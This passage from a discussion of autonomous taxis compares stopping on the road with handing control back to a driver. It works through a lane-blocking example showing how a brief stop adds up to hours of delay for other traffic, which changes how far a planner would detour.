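which simplifies to S < T. The number of sleeping passengers drops out, provided both cars stop equally well. What matters is whether an average stop is safer than an average takeover, and that depends on the road. A stop on a wide shoulder may well be safer than a rushed takeover in fog, while a stop in a fast lane may not be.

A stopped car also delays everyone behind it. For example, a road might have two lanes in one direction, each able to carry 1,800 cars an hour, and total traffic of 2,400 cars an hour. If a taxi blocks one lane for 10 minutes, a queue of 100 cars builds up and takes another 5 minutes to clear. The other drivers lose a total of 12.5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for the taxi's passenger.

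A planner that counts everyone's time equally would therefore treat a 1% chance of such a stop as equivalent to about 7.6 minutes of delay. With one passenger aboard, it would accept a detour of up to that length to use a road where the car could stop on a shoulder. If it counted only the passenger's delay, it would accept a detour of up to 6 seconds.
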